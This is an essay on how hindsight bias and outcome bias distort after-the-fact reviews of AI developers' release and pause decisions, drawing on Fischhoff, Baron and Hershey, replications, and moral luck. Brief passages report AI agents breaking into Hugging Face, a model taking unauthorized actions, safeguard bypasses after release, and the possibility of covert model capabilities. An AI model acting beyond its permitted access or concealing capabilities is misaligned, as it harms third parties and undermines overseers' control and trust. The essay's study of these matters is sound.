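# Hindsight Bias and Outcome Bias in Reviewing AI Developers' Risk Decisions

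## What an after-the-fact review of an AI risk decision has to judge

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as having been more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, as worse when it ends badly than when it ends well. Psychologists have produced both in experiments, and both can distort a review of what an AI company did before its system caused harm. Such a review concerns a risk decision, which is a developer's choice to release, continue, delay, restrict or stop an AI model or test under uncertainty about harm. Reviewers nearly always know how the choice turned out.

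Suppose a developer has built a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its staff and outside testers spend two months trying to use the model for attacks, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. The staff estimate that there is still a 1 in 100 chance that someone will get past the safeguards within a year and do serious damage. They estimate that damage at $2 billion and the benefit of release, mostly from defenders fixing flaws sooner, at $150 million. The expected loss is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, which is far less than the benefit, so release looks right. They record their testing and estimates and release the model. Seven months later, a criminal group uses it to shut down a chain of hospitals.

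The attack happened, but that doesn't prove the chance was higher than 1 in 100. A reviewer can fairly ask whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the developer honestly weighed the revenue it collects against the damage that hospitals bear, but the answers were already fixed on the day of release. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, call the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome basic to all decision analysts. They quote the decision analyst Edwards, who considers a decision a bet and says that evaluating it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". They argue that information that arrives only after a choice has no direct bearing on the choice's quality, because nobody could have used it.

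Judging a decision *ex ante* means judging it from the position before the outcome was known, and judging it *ex post* means judging it from the position after. The statistician Mark Otto illustrates the difference in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026) with a forecaster who follows a series of measurements and has only the data up to today. When the series suddenly jumps, the forecasts lag behind for a few periods, however good the method. A statistician who later draws a smooth curve through the whole series can also use the later data, so the curve rises through the jump as though someone had expected it. Assessing the forecaster against that curve is ex post judgement.

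### Sound decisions and good results

Otto sorts decisions by their quality and the quality of their results, and gives each of the four combinations a poker-related name. The AI examples below are invented.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | "Deserved win": a developer tests a model thoroughly, repairs what the testers find and releases it. No serious misuse follows. | "Bad beat": another developer does the same, and an attacker gets through with a technique that no competent tester had reason to try. |
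| **Unsound decision** | "Dumb luck": a developer skips a test that its own rules require, to meet a launch date. Nobody happens to exploit the weakness. | "Just deserts": a developer skips the same test, and an attacker exploits the very weakness it would have exposed. |

"Sound" has to mean sensible given what the developer knew and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. If only what the developer knew counted, a company could make a risky release count as sound by not testing for the risks.

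Real decisions are harder to classify. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public log of changes to its safety rules, and the October 2024 entry covers the first year under those rules. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to draw out everything a model can do. Without them, a test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and changed its procedures, but this was the company's assessment of its own conduct. The process was flawed and no harm resulted, but whether the decision was unsound depends on how much the weak tests could have hidden.

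A possible example for the "bad beat" cell comes from Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. The commentary accepts that Anthropic's cautious roll-out of its Fable model was justified, and adds that people apparently got round the safeguards soon after release. A bypass is not yet a harm, so on that description the event is at most a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but, through chance or a late intervention, did not.

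Otto thinks good outcomes need the same audit as bad ones, and he finds one of his own cases hard to judge. A team advising on duck-hunting rules followed its statistical model and allowed a liberal season in a dry year with few ducks, partly out of commitment to the method. The result was tolerable because the regulators then used less than the full season they had. Otto still asks whether the team should have understood the model's recommendation better before following it, and he leaves open whether the result was a deserved win or dumb luck.

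Decisions that turn out well are seldom reviewed. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that succeeded. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy-oriented definitions of an AI incident require harm to have occurred, and that the field has no widely adopted system for spotting near misses. So most reviews examine decisions that were followed by harm, and poor decisions that happened to turn out well go largely unexamined.

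### What developers decide, and what they leave on record

Outsiders notice decisions to release a model, but developers make several other kinds of decisions, including whether to restrict access. In August 2026, Anthropic was using a model it called Model 2 heavily inside the company and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Developers also restrict access partially. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as giving some models to selected partners first.

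Escalating a case means moving it up to stricter safeguards or more senior people. OpenAI did this on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

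Stopping can be temporary and need not follow an accident. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an essay from the same day in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

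After release, a developer has more than a yes-or-no choice. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of steps for a developer that still controls access to its model. It can block particular users, cap how often people use the model, switch off features, forbid certain applications or, most drastically, shut the model down. A reviewer therefore has to compare what the developer did with several alternatives, some of them easy to carry out.

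A decision to continue is the one most likely to go unrecorded, since a training run or test goes on unless someone intervenes. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of a certain kind on their most advanced models. It described the full version, a "safety case" like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as something the company was still working towards.

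The decision-time record consists of the documents, test results, warnings and estimates that existed when the developer decided. The most public part is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the risk, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the risk report.

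Two kinds of document apply the rules to actual models. A system card is published with a new model and describes the model's tested abilities and safeguards. A risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, covers several models and must explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such a record could help a later reviewer. It makes numbered claims in graded wording, for instance that unknown "severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A separate list of limitations includes the possibility that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

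If one of those limitations later matters, a hostile reviewer will read the sentence disclosing it as a warning the company ignored, while a friendly one will read the same sentence as candour. Choosing between these readings requires evidence of what staff did about the limitation, which is mostly in internal messages, meeting notes and approval forms. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to preserve this evidence, including their registers of risk assumptions and the routes by which staff approve decisions or pass concerns upwards.

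### Who reviews, and for what purpose

The first reviewer is usually the company itself, which has the best access to the record and the most to lose from it. The company may also invite outsiders to review the decision. Under its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days and excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, but it requires a full external review only in limited circumstances. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Regulators and courts don't need an invitation and can demand documents.

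Several of these may examine the same event. In one case, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in led to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a report by METR and Redwood Research, and inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists them all.

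Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators should begin with what managers decided, and that beginning with why a model behaved as it did risks giving the company a defence. This seems the right starting point, because a review of a risk decision judges people. But investigators still need to consider the model's behaviour, because whether the decision was sound depends largely on whether staff had reason to expect that behaviour.

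Reviews also differ in purpose. Some aim to learn what to change so that the harm does not recur, some to decide whether someone behaved badly enough to deserve blame or a penalty, and some to decide who should pay compensation for the loss. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine safety-critical industries in the United States report incidents, and observed that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare. The two goals need opposite designs, because staff who might report a mistake to help others avoid it will keep quiet if the same report can bring a fine.

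The purpose of a review also determines how much the decision's outcome should count. A review meant for learning should use all the available facts, including those nobody had at the time, because it is meant to advise on the next decision. Compensation depends on the outcome because it pays for a loss. Reviewers need to set later knowledge aside only when they judge fault.

Using material from one kind of review for another causes problems. Anthropic's policy, for example, commits the company to look back at certain decisions to use new models internally and to discuss whether they appear reasonable "in light of any noteworthy new information". That is the right question for learning, but it would be an unfair basis for finding fault, because the people who decided did not have the new information. The policy's roughly annual outside check covers whether the company followed its main procedures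 and leaves out substantive outcomes. Luck therefore can't affect the result much, but a badly reasoned decision could pass if the company followed those procedures.

### The two errors

A review of fault can wrongly blame people for a sound decision that ended badly, or wrongly excuse an unsound one. A reviewer who judges by results alone will make both mistakes, because unsound decisions sometimes end well.

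Suppose 100 careful developers each release a model with a 1% chance of serious harm, and 100 careless ones each release a model with a 10% chance. On average, one careful release and ten careless ones will end in harm. A reviewer who blames every developer whose release ends in harm, and no others, will then condemn one careful developer and clear 90 careless ones. Ten of the eleven harms follow carelessness, so harm is a fair reason to open a review, but it isn't enough to conclude that the developer was careless. The absence of harm is also weak evidence that a developer was careful.

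Unfair blame makes developers less candid. In the hospital case, the developer's note of a 1 in 100 risk becomes the strongest evidence against it, while a competitor that never wrote down an estimate has no such record to explain. Other companies will learn to write less down, which leaves the next reviewer with a thinner record and the staff with a vaguer idea of their own risks. Blame can also discourage corrections. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers already have reputational, financial and legal reasons not to withdraw a model, and a reviewer who treats withdrawal as an admission of fault would add another.

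Judging decisions by their outcomes also discourages useful risk-taking. By the developer's own figures, never releasing the hospital model would have meant giving up $130 million in expected net benefit. If any harm brings condemnation, however careful the developer was, withholding a model becomes the safe choice for the company even when releasing it would be better for everyone else. Caution can attract unfair blame too. If nothing goes wrong in the months after Anthropic's six-week delay, critics may call the delay wasted because nobody can point to an accident it prevented.

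Undue leniency lets careless decisions recur. Otto thinks dumb luck is the most damaging cell in the table, because people are rewarded for the decision before anyone notices the flaw in how they made it. If the careless developer makes five releases in a row, each with an independent 10% chance of causing serious harm, there is a 59% chance that none will. In that case, the company has a clean record to show its board, and its staff have seen five releases go well despite a skipped test.

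## Hindsight bias: how knowing the outcome inflates judged foreseeability

Researchers measure hindsight bias as the gap between the probability people give an event before they know whether it happened and the higher probability they give it once they know it did, even when they try to judge from the earlier position. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) imagine a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency in August 2008. After Obama wins in November, the voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%.

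Learning from an event is different from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs describe a physician who saw no tumour in an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows the tumour plainly, and the patient sues. Whoever treats the patient now should use the later image. But an expert who testifies that the first physician should have seen the tumour is judging that physician by an image the physician didn't have.

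### Three forms of the bias

Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias. In memory distortion, people misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is the belief that, given the circumstances, nothing else could have happened. Foreseeability is the belief that a person could have known what would happen ("I knew it would happen").

A reviewer of someone else's decision should worry most about whether the outcome was foreseeable. This is easy to confuse with whether it was inevitable, but an outcome can be one without being the other. Suppose one odd string of characters always switches off a model's safeguards. If enough attackers try, a bypass is close to inevitable, but whether the developer could have foreseen it depends on whether reasonable testing would have found the string.

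Memory distortion is less of a danger for reviewers, who seldom made a forecast of their own, but it affects the witnesses they interview. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a founding paper of the field from 1975, describes an early demonstration. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. An engineer's memory of how likely an accident seemed is therefore a poor substitute for what the engineer wrote at the time.

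The forms of hindsight bias can change in different directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recall of their expectations shifted towards the outcome by about 7 points, but their ratings of foreseeability fell by about 13 points and their ratings of inevitability by about 9. Evidence for one form is therefore weak evidence for another, and we can learn only a little from studies of memory about how reviewers judge foreseeability.

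### Fischhoff's experiments

In Baruch Fischhoff's first experiment, students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, with four possible outcomes. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It included facts that favoured each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients, Mrs Dewar and George.

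Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One read the passage alone. The other four read it with a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as the true one, a different outcome for each group, so three of these four groups received a false report. Everyone then divided 100% among the four outcomes. For the Gurkha passage, with 20 English-speaking students in each group, the average probabilities were:

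| Outcome | Students given no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this test with different passages and classes, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than uninformed students did. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. False reports also raised the probabilities, so the students weren't simply recognising the truth once told it. Only 2.1% of the informed students gave the reported outcome 100%, but just over 70% put it above the uninformed group's average, compared with the roughly half expected by chance.

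The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. Hebrew-speaking students who were given no outcome rated the sentence about British officers learning caution 4.28 on average. The average was 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. Similarly, a limitation listed in a developer's risk report could seem more important after a harm that happens to match it.

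This experiment alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the informed students judged the probabilities from a passage that included the outcome. Fischhoff conceded that some of the rise could be sensible learning from that information. His other two experiments are stronger evidence of a mistake because the task had a right answer, which was whatever people who didn't know the outcome would say.

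In the second experiment, 80 statistics students read the passages with an outcome attached and had to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than uninformed students had. The average excess was 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 among students who made no attempt to ignore the outcome. One weakness is that the uninformed figures came from the students in the first experiment, so Fischhoff was comparing different classes rather than groups drawn at random from one class. Another is that the Gurkha passage showed little effect this time, with an average rise of about one point across its four outcomes, which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error.

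The third experiment had its own uninformed groups, and its task was the closest to a reviewer's. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome credited the others with more foresight in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average. Their guesses also resembled the answers that students in the second experiment gave for themselves, and Fischhoff concluded that people project their own judgments onto others. A reviewer who asks what a competent developer would have expected may instead be giving an inaccurate estimate of what they would have expected themselves.

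### Why an outcome looks predictable afterwards

A reviewer who knows about the hospital attack in the earlier example will more readily think of whatever in the developer's file fits it, perhaps one tester's remark about ransomware, than of the dozens of tests that found nothing. Roese and Vohs call this process knowledge updating, in which new information strengthens the memories that agree with it while those that conflict remain inactive. They cite an experiment by Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter, and some of them learned that it ended in rape. A week later, these readers misremembered details in ways that fitted the ending.

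The reviewer now tries to work back to how things looked before the attack, but starts from the outcome and doesn't move far enough away from it. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres high and then learns that it is 324. When later asked to recall the original guess, the person starts from 324, adjusts downwards and stops too soon, at perhaps 200.

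Learning about other cases may have a similar effect. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate a 2023 finding about people who estimated a quantity for several objects. People's memory of their estimate for an object drifted towards the true value even when they had learned only the true values of other objects of the same kind. The bias came with better estimates for new objects, which suggests that it is partly a side effect of learning. If this carries over to incidents, a reviewer who has since read about attacks on other companies' models may overrate what the developer could have known, even without knowing how this case ended.

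People also build a causal story, and a good story makes the outcome look inevitable. Roese and Vohs draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people looking ahead can appreciate that many causes may combine to produce many different results, but in hindsight they search for the cause of the one result that occurred and so lose sight of chance. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost.

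Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Yopchick and Kim in which people read about an invented battle, learned who had won, and estimated how likely that result would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. They showed hindsight bias when the text gave a relevant reason for the victory, such as better troop discipline, but not when it gave an irrelevant detail, such as an army marching west. When the better-disciplined side lost, the bias reversed, and people thought an uninformed reader would have found the actual result less likely. An outcome that is hard to explain may therefore produce no hindsight bias. Since incident investigations are meant to provide explanations, a thorough one may well make the incident look more foreseeable than a thin one does.

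Hindsight bias is stronger when an outcome is easy to explain, because people mistake the ease of explaining an event for its predictability. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, participants who had to give two explanations of what happened, an easier task than giving ten, showed more hindsight bias than those who had to give ten. The pattern reversed when participants had to explain how things could have gone differently, because struggling to find ten ways made the actual outcome seem more certain. The effects disappeared when the experimenters led people to blame their difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

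Motives also affect hindsight bias. People are uncomfortable with the idea that serious harm can happen at random, and Roese and Vohs report that those with a stronger need for control or for firm answers show more of the bias. Self-esteem can increase or decrease it. People who were in control of a situation that went wrong tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes them look perceptive. In a review of an AI incident, the company's staff are in the first position and outside critics in the second, so each side's account of what was foreseeable deserves some suspicion.

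Researchers still disagree about how these mechanisms fit together. Fischhoff favoured the idea that people unknowingly absorb the outcome into what they know, which would explain why his students couldn't undo it. Bernstein and colleagues cite evidence that the process takes effort. In one experiment, people holding a two-digit number in mind showed the bias, but those holding an eight-digit number did not. However, participants had to rehearse the number both while learning the correct answer and while recalling their own, so the experiment can't show which step the distraction disrupted.

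### Replications and the size of the effect

Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on hindsight bias by 2012, yet few researchers had closely repeated the 1975 experiments. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the one in which people try to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, they found an average effect of d = 0.60. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. At 0.60, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than roughly 73% of people who don't.

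Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977). People read about a scientific experiment and judged how likely a result was to recur if the experiment was run again. Those who knew the result had occurred were more confident than those who considered it only as a possibility. The replication, with 608 participants, found an effect size of d = 0.40.

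By contrast, in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) ran the ignore-the-outcome experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. Pooling all the comparisons gave d = 0.12, which means the average informed person scored higher than only about 55% of the uninformed. The abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, but 0.12 is far from the middle of that range. The interval may contain a misprint, so it is a poor guide to whether the true effect could be zero. If the upper end is right, though, the effect is well below the one Chen and colleagues found, and chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

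The replication atlas of FORRT, a network that promotes open research, lists three replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper and scores them as one success and two failures. The two failures, Seda and colleagues and Pinto (2024), may describe the same Brazilian data. Both extended the experiment to symptoms of depression, and their summaries report no difference in almost the same words. If the data are the same, the score should be one success and one failure.

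Nobody has established why the two results differ, but several explanations are plausible. Fischhoff's figures varied a good deal between passages, and the Gurkha passage showed almost no bias in the experiment that both teams repeated. Yopchick and Kim's work suggests that the bias depends on whether readers find a convincing reason for the outcome in the text, and readers in another country half a century later may not find the same reasons. The result could also depend on how clearly an experiment contrasts the view in hindsight with the view from before the event. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people who judged with hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 59%. When the experimenters then asked for the view from before the event, the same people's average fell to 49%, a drop as large as the usual bias.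 Fischhoff's students did not make this correction.

The meta-analyses found effects between those of the two replications. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. They called this small and estimated that the bias would change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on the task and the kind of outcome. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found d = 0.39. Only 12 of the 95 were unpublished, and journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

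Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as how tall a tower is. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to what an incident reviewer reads. They also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. That makes the Brazilian result harder to explain, because Seda and colleagues describe their outcomes as neutral.

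*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* adds to the evidence for memory distortion. In that study, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories shifted towards how well they had actually done (d = 0.36). But Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) found in *Hindsight bias redefined* that participants were well aware afterwards that they had been uncertain, and that their hindsight judgements were accurate in several respects. The paper calls "knew it all along" a misnomer.

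Fischhoff, who started the field, is more confident in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). He reports that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. These varied findings are a good reason to believe that the bias exists, despite the failure in Brazil, but a weaker reason to expect a large bias in any particular review, because the effect varies so much with the material and the task.

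Even a moderate shift can change a verdict when the risk is close to the acceptable limit. In the hospital example, releasing the model made sense as long as the chance of serious damage stayed below 7.5%, the point at which the expected loss equals the $150 million benefit. Fischhoff calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled its judged odds on average. Doubling the odds raises the developer's 1% estimate to about 2%, at which the release still looks right, but adding his average increase of 10.8 percentage points raises it to nearly 12%, at which the release looks reckless. His data can't show which calculation is more accurate for a 1% risk, because even his least likely outcome started at 6.3%, rising to 12.3% among students who read that it had happened.

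## Outcome bias: judging the same decision by how it ended

Outcome bias changes a reviewer's rating of a decision even when everyone agrees on how likely the harm was, whereas hindsight bias changes the reviewer's estimate of that likelihood. For example, a reviewer can accept that the chance of harm was 1 in 100 and still think worse of the people who took that chance because the harm occurred.

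Suppose independent experts examine the file of the developer whose model a criminal group used against a chain of hospitals. They agree that, on the day of release, the chance of serious damage within a year was 1%. Two reviewers then receive the file and the experts' figure. One also reads that criminals attacked the hospitals, and the other reads that the year passed without serious misuse. Each reviewer estimates the chance of harm at the time of release and rates the decision to release from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). The answers below are invented.

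| | Reviewer who reads that no harm followed | Reviewer who reads about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Hindsight bias alone** | Chance of harm 1%, rating 2 | Chance of harm 9%, rating −2 |
| **Outcome bias alone** | Chance of harm 1%, rating 2 | Chance of harm 1%, rating −1 |

A reviewer with hindsight bias reasons soundly from a wrong estimate of the risk. Releasing the model made sense only if the risk was below 7.5%, so a reviewer who thinks it was 9% gives the decision a low rating, but would raise the rating after accepting the experts' figure. A reviewer with outcome bias already accepts that figure, so arguing about the probability won't help. Both biases can affect the same review, and Baron and Hershey expected them to distort it more together than either would alone.

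### Baron and Hershey's five experiments

A reviewer often knows less than the person who made the decision, so a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey told participants everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities. The only thing they added was the outcome.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. They were asked to judge "the quality of thinking that went into it". One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending,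 the successful version scored an average of 0.70 points higher.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four said they hadn't taken it into account, but all four had given higher average ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

In the second experiment, 41 participants rated decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. One case resembles a common accusation against developers, that they skipped a test. A woman had a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance was at least 20%. The available X-ray was so inaccurate that even a positive result would have raised the chance to only about 17%. Since the test also had costs and risks, the doctor was right not to order it. Participants still rated that decision −1.0 when the woman turned out to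 be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. Doctors who ordered the test scored 16.8 and 11.2 in the same two situations. Before criticising a developer for a missing test, a reviewer should therefore check whether any result could have changed the decision.

Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it, as a death in surgery draws attention to the risk of dying. They asked participants to rate how much each argument mattered. The ratings shifted in the expected direction when a doctor had chosen surgery, but not when the patient had chosen it or in the cases about testing. Attention can therefore explain only part of the bias.

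Participants judging medical cases may suspect that the doctor knew something more, so the third experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. The 40 participants rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated taking the safe $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3). A developer that holds back a model may similarly look wise or timid depending on what happens to a rival that releases one.

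The fourth experiment addressed the possibility that participants understood "bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly. It counted ratings of decisions only from the 29 people who said that the outcome should not affect their ratings. It also specified that the doctor who decided never performed the operation, so a death couldn't reflect clumsy surgery. These participants still rated successful decisions higher, but by only 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. Participants who thought the outcome was irrelevant to a doctor's future competence also predicted greater competence after a success, by 3.4 points out of 100.

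The fifth experiment gave each of 111 students only one ending. Each participant imagined a fellow student choosing twice between two decks of cards, where a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. In one version, the fellow student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched. A black card suggests that the deck holds fewer red ones, so switching made sense after a loss but not after a win. Yet participants trusted the student more after a win, when the reasoning was worse. Of the 29 who read about wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

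The participants were small groups of students, and the effect ranged from slight to large. Baron and Hershey also acknowledged that participants may not have fully believed they knew everything the decision-maker did.

### A larger test with one ending for each person

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people. In the original study, the same students rated both endings, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. In the replication, each person read only one ending, just as a reviewer of a real case sees only one outcome. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision to operate an average of 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when the patient died. The effect was d = 1.10 when the doctor had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. These effects are two to three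 times the average that the meta-analyses found for hindsight bias.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other decisions. The study used a single story, and participants could rate the decision only after correctly answering whether the operation had succeeded, which may have made the outcome more prominent. Every participant was told the outcome, so the study can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. The average rating was favourable even when the patient died.

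Aiyer and colleagues found that people held the decision-maker more responsible after a success (an average of 6.01 out of 7) than after a death (5.51), the opposite of what they had expected. They asked about responsibility for the decision to operate, which can mean credit as well as blame, and did not ask about blame separately. By contrast, in *Investigators are human too*, a study of investigations into patient safety incidents, participants held staff more responsible as the harm grew more severe, although they didn't judge the incidents more avoidable. A review that asks only who was "responsible" could therefore get some answers about credit and others about blame.

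People who read about a success were also more inclined to think that most others would have chosen the operation (4.04 out of 5, against 3.78). The outcome could therefore also bias a reviewer who tries to be fair by asking what other competent developers would have done.

Most of Baron and Hershey's students thought outcomes shouldn't count when judging a decision. In the replication, only 44 people thought so, and even they rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96. Everyone else was neutral or thought the outcome should count. They gave this opinion after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings. But they may have meant it, and there is a serious philosophical case for counting outcomes.

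### Moral luck

Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, uses the term "moral luck" for cases where we judge people morally for something that depends in significant part on factors beyond their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) adds that the judgement must be correct. Experiments can show that people blame others for bad luck, but not that this blame is correct.

Nagel's example is a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. If we compare him with an equally careless driver who meets no child, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

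1. Both drivers were equally careless.
2. Neither could control whether a child ran into the road.
3. The driver who killed a child deserves more blame.
4. Therefore, a person can deserve more blame because of something outside that person's control.

The conclusion contradicts the principle that people deserve blame only for what they can control. Resolving the contradiction requires either accepting moral luck and giving up that principle, or rejecting the third premise. Nagel finds both the principle and the premise compelling and sees no satisfactory way out. He compares blame for results to strict liability (liability without fault), which he writes "may have its legal uses but seems irrational as a moral position".

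Nagel nevertheless denies that a decision made under uncertainty can be reasonable enough, given what was known, to rule out blame whatever the outcome. He argues that if Hitler had died after occupying the Sudetenland, Neville Chamberlain's agreement at Munich would still have betrayed the Czechs, but it would not have been the moral disaster we remember. Nagel doesn't think such verdicts depend on hindsight, because we can say in advance what the verdict would be for each outcome. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if the baby is safe.

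Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase "moral luck", goes further in an essay reproduced by Information Philosopher. He imagines the painter Gauguin leaving people who depend on him to pursue his art, and claims that only success could justify the choice. Failing as a painter would prove Gauguin wrong, but an injury that stopped him from painting would not. On this view, a developer that releases a model because it trusts its safeguards might have to wait to learn whether the release was justified.

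Even if moral luck exists, it does little to justify blaming a careful developer. Nagel says that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. He suggests that blame for negligence works like the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result, so there is no blame without fault. He concedes that this formula fits decisions under uncertainty less well.

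The third premise can also be challenged, because it may confuse blame for the decision with the duty to repair the harm. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander can't share, and may want to make some kind of amends. Williams also accepts that we may owe compensation for damage we cause involuntarily, because it can be unfair to leave the victim with the cost. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on compensation law and restorative justice for ways to respond to people like the driver without blaming them.

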